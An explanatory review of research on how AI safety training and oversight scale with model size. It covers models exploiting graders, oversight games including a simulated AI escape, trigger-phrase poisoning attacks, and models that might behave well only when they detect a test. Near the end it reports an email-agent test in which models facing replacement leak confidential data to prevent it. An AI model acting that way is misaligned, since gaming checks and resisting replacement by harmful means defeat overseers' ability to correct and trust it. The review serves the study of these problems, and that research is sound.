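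Frontier models also exploit graders. In one set of tool-use tasks, 13 models did so at rates from 0% to 22.3%. Closing loopholes in the graders cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering success on the tasks, so developers can remove much of this error without a larger checker.

There is much less evidence about behaviour outside the checked cases. In a longer run, Dash and colleagues' model improved from 87.6% to 90.2% on a mathematics test, though its reinforcement learning included no mathematics. A model trained with the exact program as its checker followed instructions best but reached only 87.8% in mathematics. So the most accurate checker doesn't necessarily produce the widest improvement. None of these experiments tests whether a model trained to obey checkable safety rules also becomes more honest or careful where no rule applies.

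### What if the model being checked improves too?

A checker that gets better can still fall behind the model it checks. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and GPT-4o, as both writers and checkers. Stronger writers' mistakes were harder to detect. Gupta and Joshi cite one case from this study in which a checker rejected 68% of a weaker writer's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger writer's.

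The table combines those two rates with invented error rates, and assumes that the checker accepts every correct answer:

| | Weaker writer | Stronger writer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers before checking | 40% | 15% |
| Share of wrong answers the checker rejects | 68% | 17% |
| Wrong answers among those accepted | 17.6% | 12.8% |

The stronger writer makes less than half as many mistakes as the weaker one, but the error rate among accepted answers falls by only about a quarter. A method that trains on accepted answers, as CAPE does, would get the smaller improvement.

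A developer can also enlarge the checker. Song and colleagues found that checking helped more as the checker grew and less as the writer grew, with the other model's size held fixed. When both grew together, the relative gain from checking rose in mathematics but stayed near zero for trivia. Zhou and colleagues found cases where GPT-4o was no more useful than a 7-billion-parameter checker because neither helped much. These cases involved strong writers or very easy or very hard problems.

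These studies mostly measure honest mistakes. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied models with instructions to defeat an overseer. They gave each model one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent, using the Elo system from chess:

chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

They then plotted these ratings against each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. The slopes show which role benefits more from general ability.

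Suppose an overseer and an opponent start with equal ratings and both gain 200 points of general ability. If each of those points adds one point to the opponent's rating and half a point to the overseer's, the opponent ends up 100 points ahead, and the overseer's chance of winning falls from 50% to 36%. If the two rates are swapped, the overseer's chance rises to 64%. A developer therefore has to know both rates to predict whether oversight will improve.

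In most of the debate tests, judges improved with general ability while debaters did not. But in a game where one model hid a flaw in a program and another looked for it, the model hiding the flaw improved faster than the one looking for it. This was mainly because its flaws worked more often, and they were no harder to detect.

Engels and colleagues also estimated how well oversight would work against a model 400 general points stronger than the first overseer. They allowed a chain of overseers, in which each trusted model helps oversee a slightly stronger one.

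| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Hidden flaws in code | 10.0% |
| A simulated escape by an AI | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is less reassuring than it looks, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. All four figures rely on simple games and prompted opponents, so they are weak evidence about real training, but they do show that the result depends heavily on the task.

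### Do checkers share the trained model's mistakes?

A checker is less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the model it checks, even if it is very accurate. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often models make the same mistakes. Like the agreement score for human raters, their measure corrects for agreement expected by chance, which it calculates from each model's accuracy. It counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

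Across 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, more accurate models made mistakes that were more alike. The comparisons were only between models from different developers, so companies reusing their own models can't fully explain the trend.

In a test of nine judges and 39 models, judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were similar to their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%).

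In a related experiment, strong models trained on weaker models' labels gained more when the two made different mistakes. All these results are correlations, and multiple-choice questions may not reflect how models share errors in longer answers.

As with human raters, adding judges helps only if their errors differ. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier judges together provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

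The problem also affects experiments that use a separate model to measure the result. In another study in the survey, training against judges that reasoned before deciding produced answers that also fooled the separate "gold" judge. A panel of frontier models from different companies is better than one judge, but it may still miss mistakes that all the models share.

Checkers with different weaknesses can still work better together. Song and colleagues improved results by keeping only answers that passed several kinds of check. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) found that a combination of weak checkers chose better answers than other methods and kept its advantage as the number of candidate answers grew.

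### Can proofs and programs avoid these problems?

Some checkers don't rely on a model's judgment. Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. It doesn't need to grow with the model it checks, and shared blind spots can't bias it toward that model. Running a program is also an objective test, but only for the inputs tried. Such checkers are a strong answer to both objections when developers can state the goal exactly, because a more capable model may find more valid proofs but can't get an invalid one accepted.

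The remaining errors are in how the goal is stated. Gupta and Joshi report that an audit of five collections of formal problems produced 4,833 findings, including statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove. In another study, a model translated answers into formal statements before the system tried to prove them, and about 15% of the answers that passed were still wrong. Software tests are weaker still. On 28.5% of sampled tasks in a well-known coding benchmark, an attacker found a change known to be wrong that passed the tests.

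Safety goals vary in how much of them a program can check:

| Safety goal | What a program can check | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| An agent stays within its permissions | Every file and network address it uses is on an approved list | Whether it used its permissions for a harmful purpose |
| Code is secure | A stated property, such as no access to forbidden memory | Whether the list of properties is complete |
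| Sources are real | The link opens and the quoted words appear there | Whether the source supports the claim |
| An assistant doesn't flatter | Its answer to a factual question stays the same when the user states an opinion | Whether its praise is deserved |
| An assistant doesn't help with serious harm | The answer contains no item from a fixed list | Whether the information would help someone cause harm |

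Exact checks work best for the first two goals. A developer can often enforce these goals directly by blocking a forbidden action before it takes effect, so safety doesn't depend entirely on what the model learned. The last two depend mostly on context and on how people will use the answer. A larger model may judge these better, but the developer must then rely again on the judgment of a model that may share biases with the one it is checking.

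## Does it take more or less safety training to correct a larger model?

In the few controlled experiments so far, larger models usually needed fewer training examples to correct a given failure. Each example takes more compute in a larger model, so the total compute still rose for some failures, though more slowly than model size. This advantage may disappear near the largest sizes tested. The advantage doesn't appear consistently in comparisons of released models, probably because their developers trained them in different ways.

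### Why an exponent of 1 is the dividing line

Canale defines the safety burden as the amount of a stated resource, such as examples or compute, that a given training method needs to bring one kind of failure below a fixed rate. The proposed law for each failure is:

burden = a × N^α

N is the size of the model, a is the burden at size 1, and α sets how fast the burden grows. Both a and α vary with the failure and the method of correcting it.

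Suppose a developer's training budget grows in proportion to N. The share of the budget that safety training takes is then proportional to N^(α − 1). In this invented example, the share is 1% for the smallest model:

| Model size | Share if α = 0.5 | Share if α = 1 | Share if α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 100% |

Canale labels an exponent below 1 "scaling helps", which is easy to misread. With an exponent of 0.5, a model 100 times larger still needs ten times as much safety training to correct. The amount shrinks relative to the budget, but it falls in absolute terms only if the exponent is negative.

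The dividing line moves if the budget grows at a different rate. Hoffmann and colleagues advise training a model ten times larger on about ten times as much text, which makes pretraining compute grow as N² and puts the dividing line at 2. For a team that can afford only a fixed number of human-written examples, the dividing line is 0.

The exponent also depends on whether a study counts examples or compute. Training on one example takes compute proportional to model size, N, so the exponent for compute is one higher than the exponent for examples. A compute exponent of 1 means that every model needs the same number of examples, and a lower exponent means that larger models need fewer.

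Canale classifies a burden as growing more slowly than the budget if the whole interval for α lies below 0.9, at about the same rate if it lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and faster if it lies above 1.1. If the interval crosses either threshold, the result is undetermined.

### Defending a spam filter

Canale's first measurement used data from *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024). The researchers turned Pythia models into classifiers that could, for example, separate spam from ordinary email. An attacker added ten tokens to the end of a message and kept changing them to make the classifier fail. In adversarial training, researchers find successful attacks, train the classifier on them with the correct labels, and repeat.

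Without adversarial training, larger classifiers were only slightly more robust. Chance differences between runs could outweigh a twofold difference in size, and sometimes a tenfold one. With adversarial training, larger classifiers improved in fewer rounds and seemed to level off at a lower rate of successful attacks. But Howe and colleagues pointed out that each round takes more compute for a larger model, so the smaller ones might catch up with the same total compute.

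Canale measured the compute directly, using later data from the same project that covered eight model sizes from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. The total included the compute used to search for attacks and to train on them. Counting stopped once at most 10% of attacks succeeded at two consecutive checkpoints, as long as accuracy on ordinary messages had dropped by no more than 2 points.

For spam, the exponent was 0.60, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78. By that estimate, the largest model needed about 33 times as much adversarial training compute as the smallest, although it was about 340 times larger. All the models were pretrained on the same amount of text, so their pretraining compute was proportional to their size. Adversarial training compute therefore fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. The number of training examples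 fell by a factor of about 12.

Two other tasks had exponents of 0.35 and 0.40, and a fourth had an exponent of 0.49 that was too uncertain to classify. Canale also fitted the spam law without the largest model, and the amounts of safety training that model needed fell within the predicted range. This is a useful test, but the range was wide because individual results typically differed from the fitted line by a factor of about 1.8.

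The main weakness is that the training recipe changed with model size. To keep total compute similar, the original team trained the smallest model for 60 rounds and the largest for only 5. The training attacks also grew stronger over those rounds, from 8 search steps to 64, so the smallest model trained on weak attacks for many rounds before reaching strong ones, while the largest reached them almost immediately. This probably overstated how much training the small models needed and made the exponent too low. The four smallest models had the same number of rounds, and their exponent was 0.25, but its interval of −0.37 to 0.87 is too wide to be conclusive.

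The exponent also depends on the training method. When the team trained the classifiers on random tokens instead of carefully chosen ones, no model of any size reached the 10% target against the stronger attack. At best, 15% to 35% of attacks still succeeded, so the burden could not be plotted against size.

All these figures are for an attacker of fixed strength. The published version of the Pythia study found that attacks scaled faster than adversarial training, according to Canale's review of earlier work. A defence that takes a shrinking share of the developer's budget could still fail against attackers whose budgets are growing too.

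### Correcting three failures in Qwen2.5

For the second measurement, Canale used the same training recipe on seven Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Training started from each model's released pretrained version and adjusted only a small set of added weights. The tests were two-choice questions about three kinds of failure.

In the flattery prompts, a user described themselves and gave an opinion before asking a question. Training taught the model to give the same answer it would have given without this introduction. The target was for the model's answer to match the user's view at most 55% of the time, compared with a reference level of 50%.

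For truthfulness, the model answered questions that invite common misconceptions, and the target was at most 10% false answers. For stated dispositions, it answered questions on topics such as power, wealth and its own survival, including whether it would like to run a small country. The target was at most 5% risky answers.

Canale counted the examples each model needed to reach its target without losing more than 2 points on a test of general knowledge. The intervals below are wider than usual because they allow for five analyses at once. The last two columns compare the largest model with the smallest, using the fitted exponents.

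| Failure | Exponent in compute | Interval | Compute needed | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | 0.8 times | 0.5% as many |
| Risky dispositions | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | 11 times | 8% as many |
| Flattery | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | 83 times | 58% as many |

The amount of safety training needed to correct false answers and risky dispositions grew more slowly than model size. For flattery, it is unclear whether the amount grew faster or slower, because the exponent relating it to model size could be above or below 1.

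Part of the uncertainty about flattery came from a single run. The only planned run at 72 billion parameters needed between 2,048 and 4,096 examples, which made flattery look much harder to correct at the largest size. Canale added two more runs, and both needed only 128 to 256 examples, about the same as models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. With all three runs, the exponent was 0.83, but it was still undetermined. The test items add uncertainty too, because all 2,000 came from 55 questions.

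A model's failure rate before correction was a poor guide to how much training it needed. Before correction, the rate of flattery rose from 61% in the smallest model to 96% in the largest, mostly because of political questions, but the larger models didn't need more examples to correct it. The rate of risky answers stayed between 37% and 48% at every size, while the number of examples needed to correct them fell sharply as models grew.

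The result for false answers is less impressive than its exponent suggests. The smallest model started with 53% false answers and the largest with 12%, so the largest had to improve by only 2 percentage points to reach the target. Canale also measured how much training it took to halve each model's own starting rate. On this measure the exponent was 0.57, with an interval reaching 1.00, compared with 0.09 when Canale applied the original target in the same way. Larger models may have needed less correction mainly because pretraining had already taught them more facts. Pretraining gave them no such advantage on risky dispositions, where the exponent barely changed in the same check, from 0.48 to 0.44.

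Correcting false answers, risky answers and flattery together may take less training than the sum of the separate figures, because training on one problem can also reduce another. Training on truthfulness lowered risky answers by 16 points on average, and training on dispositions lowered false answers by 14. Training against flattery barely affected the other two.

Canale also planted a hidden behaviour in some models. A developer who didn't know what triggered the behaviour usually failed to remove it with safety training.

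The burden includes only the compute used for training, not the work of finding failures or checking that they were fixed. In models with 3 billion or more parameters, testing alone took 45% to 71% of the processor time. The two-choice format is another limitation, because a model could partly be adapting to the format instead of becoming more truthful or less sycophantic.

### Does the advantage last in larger models?

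Most of the advantage came from the small end of the range. Canale refitted the exponents after leaving out the smallest models, and also used a curved fit to estimate the slope at the largest size:

| Models in the fit | False answers | Risky dispositions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 72 billion | −0.05 | 0.48 |
| 3 to 72 billion | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| 7 to 72 billion | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Slope at 72 billion (curved fit) | 1.15 | 0.99 |

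These are exploratory estimates, made after the results were known, and the exponents for the largest models are very imprecise, with intervals of 0.04 to 2.34 for false answers and 0.63 to 1.33 for risky dispositions. The change in exponent still matters for forecasts. If the exponent for risky dispositions stays at 0.48, correcting a model ten times larger than the biggest one tested will take about three times the compute. If it is 0.99, correcting the larger model will take almost ten times the compute, which means about as many examples as before.

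We would expect rising slopes if each burden combines several failures with different exponents, but a problem with the smallest model could also produce them. That model lost general knowledge while Canale was correcting it, and it met the target in only one of its six runs on truthfulness and dispositions. Bai and colleagues had similarly found that RLHF reduced the abilities of their smaller models but improved their 13- and 52-billion-parameter models on some tests. Large models may therefore seem easy to correct partly because very small ones are hard to correct without damage.

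A replication on five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, fits this explanation for one of the two failures. The exponents were −0.53 for false answers and 0.30 for risky dispositions, and both met Canale's rule for growing more slowly than the budget. The result for false answers held when Canale left out the smallest model and when the target was to halve each model's own starting rate. The result for dispositions did not hold without the smallest model. The exponent rose to 0.85 (interval 0.52 to 1.20), so the remaining models could have needed about the same number of examples at every size.

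Other researchers could check much of this cheaply, because the whole project's cloud computing cost about $360. The most useful additions would be open-ended answers, more runs at the largest sizes, and training that can change all of a model's weights.

### Do larger models keep what they learn?

A safety correction needs to last through later training. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) found that models tended to return towards their pretraining behaviour when trained further, and that this tendency grew stronger with model size and the amount of pretraining data. The proposed explanation is that a model learns from far more text in pretraining than in safety training.

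*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes in more detail how a larger safety-trained model gets worse faster at first and more slowly later when researchers fine-tune it on unwanted examples. The 2024 study left a precise analysis of the effect of model size to future work, so there is no exponent to compare with Canale's.

The two lines of research are compatible. A larger model could need fewer examples to reach a target and also lose the correction more quickly when its users fine-tune it. For a developer who lets customers fine-tune its models, the resources needed for repeated corrections could matter more than those needed for the first one.

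### Why released models don't settle the question

Comparing released models is much cheaper than training a controlled series and can cover much larger models. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, tested 32 open models with 3 to 235 billion parameters, using five sets of harmful requests and dozens of ways to get around a refusal. They found no general relationship between size and safety. Larger Gemma models resisted attacks better than smaller ones, but larger models in the GPT-OSS, Qwen and Llama families tended to resist them less well.

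The team concludes that larger models tend to be more vulnerable in most open families. This is weak evidence about size, partly because some families had only two models in the test. The bigger problem is that each released model represents only one combination of size and safety training, which its developer chose. Suppose these were the true rates of harmful answers:

| | 1,000 safety examples | 10,000 safety examples |
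|---|---|---|
| Small model | 20% | 8% |
| Large model | 12% | 5% |

The large model is safer at either amount of training. But if the developer used 10,000 examples for the small model and 1,000 for the large one, outsiders would see rates of 8% and 12% and conclude that size makes models less safe. If the amounts were swapped, outsiders would see 20% and 5% and greatly overestimate the benefit of size. The team acknowledges that safety data, methods and effort aren't comparable across the models it tested.

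Differences in training can be large enough to hide an effect of model size. When DeepSeek fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on examples of reasoning, the success rate of one kind of attack rose from 7.9% to 58.6%, even though the number of parameters stayed the same.

Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *aiXamine*, reduced this problem by comparing sizes within families whose members, they say, share the same post-training. They scored models from 0 to 100 on nine groups of tests and averaged the results. Qwen3.5 rose from 59.0 at 0.8 billion parameters to 73.4 at 4 billion, a fivefold increase in size, but gained only about 3 more points from the nearly sevenfold increase to 27 billion. The slowdown therefore isn't just an effect of how the chart spaces the sizes. The Gemma and Llama families also levelled off at around 4 billion.

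However, the average covers factual accuracy and secure coding as well as refusals, so it can't show whether each safety problem levels off at the same model size. Between the Qwen3.5 models with 9 and 27 billion parameters, the score for avoiding false claims rose from 70.5 to 71.5, but the score for handling harmful requests fell from 86.6 to 85.6 and the privacy score from 52.7 to 48.4.

Deniz and colleagues conclude that above about 4 billion parameters, training matters more than size. Their best evidence is a comparison of models built on the same base, in which one method of copying a stronger model's reasoning cut a robustness score from 56.9 to 2.6. This is compatible with Canale's results, because a model can need fewer examples to reach a target while its released version scores no better. The developer may have chosen a different target or stopped training sooner.

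A better training method can also change the effect of model size. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a staged version on three sizes of Qwen3, and found that the staged version's safety advantage grew with model size. On tests unlike the training data, the 8-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers 58.5% of the time after standard DPO on a dataset of about 45,000 preference comparisons. After the staged version, which used half as many comparisons, the rate was 24.4%. So even a perfectly controlled experiment on model size measures the effect of size only for the training method it used.

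### Safety text in pretraining

Developers can also start safety training before post-training. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) split pretraining documents into short passages and used a small classifier to label each one as safe or unsafe. They put the label directly after the passage and ended the text there if the passage was unsafe. A model trained on these documents learns to judge what it has just written and to stop if that text is harmful. They used the same format in later fine-tuning.

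At 1.7 billion parameters, a model trained with the marks in both pretraining and fine-tuning detected 91% of unsafe answers, compared with 80% for a model trained with them only in fine-tuning. It also marked safe answers as unsafe slightly more often.

The team repeated the comparison at 135 million, 360 million, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. At all four sizes, attacks succeeded least often against models trained with the marks in both pretraining and fine-tuning. Models trained with the marks only in fine-tuning improved quickly at recognising unsafe text as size increased, but had not caught up by 4 billion parameters. This is consistent with Canale's finding that larger models get more from each safety example, and suggests that extra examples in pretraining can still help. The sizes cover only a thirtyfold range, so the gap could close in much larger models.

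The compute needed to mark the text shouldn't grow much with model size. Reading a token takes about a third of the arithmetic that training the same model on it does, and the classifier had 0.6 billion parameters. By that rough calculation, marking adds about 12% to the pretraining compute of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, 5% at 4 billion and 0.3% at 70 billion. The team suggests that larger models might need marks only in the later part of pretraining, which would reduce the added compute further.

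The protection was much weaker when the developer lost control of the model. In the main tests, the developer could mix a few safety examples into a user's fine-tuning data and start each answer with a prompt for a safety mark. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, 7% of answers were harmful with these two measures and 79.5% without them. After fine-tuning on ordinary mathematics problems, the figures were zero and about 21%, respectively.

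### How many bad documents does it take to corrupt a model?

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attacker trying to undo the developer's work needs about the same number of malicious documents even as the model and its training text grow. They pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters and added documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack worked at every size with 250 such documents, while 100 weren't enough.

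Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. To check whether the amount of clean text mattered, the team also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount and found little difference.

The number of documents an attacker needs therefore barely grows, with an exponent close to zero, but keeping those documents out gets harder for the developer as the training data grows. Suppose one web document in a million belongs to the same attack, and a filter removes 90% of them. In a collection of 1 billion documents, 100 would remain, too few for the attack to work in these experiments. In a collection of 20 billion, 2,000 would remain, and the filter would have to remove 99.5% to leave only 100.

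Souly and colleagues saw a similar pattern in fine-tuning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests but mixed in examples where it complied after a trigger. Whether the model learned to comply after the trigger depended mainly on the number of bad examples, and adding more clean data made little difference. More ratings can average out random mistakes by human raters, but these bad examples all train the model toward the same behavior. Ordinary clean examples do little to correct it because they don't contain the trigger.

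The finding that the pretraining attack needs a constant number of bad documents is well supported, with three runs for each combination of model size, text and number of bad documents. The evidence for fine-tuning covers far fewer models and can't establish a trend with size. Canale's review also cites an experiment on models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters in which larger models were more susceptible to bad training data, so attacks might get easier as models grow.

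Further pretraining on clean data weakened one of these attacks, which made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's effect faded slowly over at least 1,700 training steps, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had spread the bad documents through the training data. They tried only three arrangements, which is too few to tell how much clean training a developer would need or whether a larger model would need more.

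## How do safety failures change as frontier models improve?

Newer frontier models tend to score better than older ones on the safety tests that developers repeat, and several recent training methods have improved behaviour in situations well outside the training data. Models still cause serious failures in real systems, however, and hardly any of the evidence for these improvements isolates the effect of model size. Researchers know somewhat more about the form failures take. The longer a model works on a task, the more its mistakes vary from one attempt to the next, but model size has a mixed effect on this variation.

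### Mistakes that repeat and mistakes that don't

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task many times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, so it reflects mistakes the model repeats. Variance is the scatter of individual answers around that average. The paper's main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance.

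Separating bias from variance matters because they suggest different dangers. A model that steadily pursued a goal its developer never intended would show bias, while one that did something different and pointless on each attempt would show variance, and its failures would look more like industrial accidents.

The Brier score, one of the paper's error measures, gives each option a 1 if the model picked it and a 0 if it didn't, then adds up the squared differences from the right answer. If a question has four options and A is right, picking A scores 0 and picking B scores 2, because the model is off by 1 on both A and B.

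| Answers over many attempts | Bias² | Variance | Error | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0% |
| A, B, C and D equally often | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 50% |
| A 60%, B 40% | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 60% |
| A 90%, B 10% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 90% |
| A 99%, B 1% | 0.0002 | 0.0198 | 0.02 | 99% |

In the third row, the average answer is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. Each is off by 0.4, so bias² is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32. The model has an error of 2 on 40% of its attempts, so its average error is 0.80. Subtracting bias² leaves a variance of 0.48.

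The last three rows show that the variance share rises as a mistake gets rarer, even when the model makes exactly the same mistake every time it fails. If a model has only one wrong answer and gives it with probability p, its variance share is 1 − p.

Over a set of questions, the share of error due to variance is the total variance divided by the total error. So the share can fall as a model improves if the remaining errors are concentrated in a few questions that the model always gets wrong.

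### Longer work and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family, which were current models in the summer of 2025. Each model usually attempted each question at least 30 times. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about AI risk, such as whether the model would accept changes to its training goals.

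On every task, the variance share was higher where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions also get longer reasoning, so the team controlled for difficulty by comparing attempts at the same question. Attempts of above-median length had a substantially higher variance share than shorter ones, though the two groups were about equally accurate. Giving a model a larger reasoning budget through the developer's settings slightly lowered the share for every model except Sonnet 4, a much weaker effect than the difference between longer and shorter attempts.

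The results on model size come mainly from Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy general-knowledge questions, the share of their error due to variance also fell, but on the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though these results were very noisy. Bias shrank at a similar rate at every difficulty, while variance shrank much more slowly on hard questions.

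Variance can make up a larger share of a model's error even as the total error falls. If a larger model cuts bias² from 0.6 to 0.2 and variance from 0.4 to 0.3, its error halves from 1.0 to 0.5, but the variance share rises from 40% to 60% because bias² shrinks faster.

The clearest trend came from toy networks with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, which Hägele and colleagues trained to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function in small steps. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers conclude that the larger networks learned the right target faster than they learned to reach it reliably. The networks span about a hundredfold range of sizes with one training recipe, which is more than most studies of language models offer, but the task is very different from any safety problem.

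Extra compute at the time of use can reduce variance. A developer who averages eight independent attempts from the 60–40 model in the table cuts the variance from 0.48 to 0.06, while bias² stays at 0.32. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this with o4-mini, averaging up to 32 answers. More attempts won't lower the bias, and averaging helps little once an agent has taken an action such as sending an email or deleting a file.

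### Does a high variance share make a model safer?

RobertM sharply criticizes the paper in a LessWrong post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, arguing that its measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. RobertM imagines a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million. Almost all of its tiny error comes from variance, but it might still be a very capable system with goals people would hate.

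Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, replied that such a model would be much less worrying than a biased one, because any wrong goal it pursued would vary across copies and over time. He made an exception for models that had learned a bad goal directly from training.

The reply is only partly convincing. In the last row of the table, variance makes up 99% of the error, yet every failure is the same. A model that sabotaged one attempt in a hundred at random, always in the same direction, would have the same variance share. Rare failures are harder for a model to build on than constant ones, but a high variance share doesn't show that the failures lack a common purpose.

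Another co-author accepted in the discussion that "coherence" was a confusing name. The study compares separate attempts at a task and doesn't measure whether the errors within a single attempt fit together. An agent could carry out a long, well-organised and harmful plan in one run and do nothing like it in the next.

The critics and the author also disagree about how model size affects the variance share. RobertM reads most of the experiments as showing that the share stays level or falls in larger models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, with four sizes from 1 to 27 billion parameters, it fell on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest. Sohl-Dickstein sees a clear positive link between intelligence and the variance share in two of three settings. One is the toy networks, and the other is a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, animals, famous humans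 and organisations by intelligence and another group ranked them by coherence. Eleven people's impressions of such a mixed list are weak evidence about language models, so RobertM's reading is better supported. Sohl-Dickstein's more modest conclusion, that greater intelligence doesn't consistently lower the share, fits the data.

The link with reasoning length is more robust, but its cause is uncertain. *Another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the questions may be responsible. A short argument might justify only one or two of the answer options, while a long one could justify any of them. Longer attempts would then produce more varied answers, whichever model made them. Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out.

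Hägele and colleagues point out a limit of their study that matters more for safety training. Bias can arise because a model falls short of its training objective, or because the objective differs from what the developer wanted. They believe the second kind was negligible in their tasks, which had known right answers. They worry that it would come to dominate if the objective were badly chosen, because the other errors all shrink as models become more capable. For example, if raters shared a taste for flattery, a better model would flatter more reliably.

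The study therefore can't show whether larger models have fewer safety failures or more consistent ones. Its size trends come from knowledge questions and the toy networks. Sohl-Dickstein says that a deceptive model's failures would count as bias, which is right if the model misbehaves during the test. If it behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test, there will be few errors to split into bias and variance.

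### Can a small amount of training change behaviour broadly?

Laboratories have recently had some success making safety training carry over to new situations. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (June 2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues described an OpenAI experiment that changed only 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data. The new data were realistic conversations testing 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in 12 domains such as health, law and engineering. In one conversation, a user asks whether a medical trial the assistant cited earlier really exists, and the model is rewarded for plainly withdrawing the claim.

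A comparison model was trained from the same starting point with the same compute, but only on standard data. On new conversations of the same kind, the average trait score was 0.406 for the comparison model and 0.607 for the model trained with the new data. The better test was a set of 53 other evaluations, covering deception, cheating on tasks, health advice and more. The model trained with the new data did better on 44 of them, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

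The benefits of the training also carried over to other domains. When Jagadeesh and colleagues trained the model only on health conversations, it improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. On programming tasks that no honest solution could pass, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

In a control experiment, the team kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following instead of the traits. This produced no significant gain on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas rewarding the traits produced significant gains on seven. Compute and data were the same, so the errors that disappeared came from the training signal. In CAPE's terms, they were epistemic errors, and more training on the old reward would probably not have removed them.

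Some of the gain may come from more cautious refusals. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the comparison model, and its refusals in everyday chat rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. But counting only cases where both models answered, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

It is harder to rule out that the models recognized the tests. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used material from real conversations with users, and the average gain on these was 3.6 points, which implies an average of about 11.5 points on the other 37. The artificial tests may instead have had more room for improvement or been closer to the training data. Still, 3.6 points is probably the better guide to what users would notice.

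The trained model was also harder to corrupt. Instructing the models to act as bad medical advisers lowered the comparison model's average score on health evaluations from 0.395 to 0.144, but lowered the trait-trained model's score only from 0.455 to 0.336. Fine-tuning on harmful medical advice also damaged the trait-trained model's behaviour outside medicine much less than it damaged that of a model with no reinforcement learning. This last comparison can't separate the effect of the traits from the effect of reinforcement learning in general.

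All of these runs started from the same model, so they don't show whether 5% of the data would have more or less effect in a larger one.

### Does it help to explain the rules?

Anthropic researchers have instead given the model the reasons behind the behaviour they want. Examples of good behaviour usually fit several explanations. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that learns to prefer cream cheese to Brie. It could be learning to like affordable things, American things, or only cream cheese.

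One proposed remedy is to add a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, in which the model trains on synthetic documents about its specification, the developer's written account of how the model should behave and why. In one experiment, two 8-billion-parameter models trained on documents about different specifications and were then fine-tuned on identical cheese preferences. Afterwards, one favoured affordable art and transport, while the other favoured American positions on politics and culture.

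The safety experiment put a model in charge of a company's email. The model discovered that the company might replace it, and it had a chance to prevent this by harmful means, such as leaking confidential data. The specification explained, among other things, how fear of being shut down can distort judgement. The fine-tuning examples were ordinary short conversations that involved no tools or long tasks.

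| Training | Qwen2.5-32B: harmful actions | Qwen3-32B: harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| Before the safety training | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

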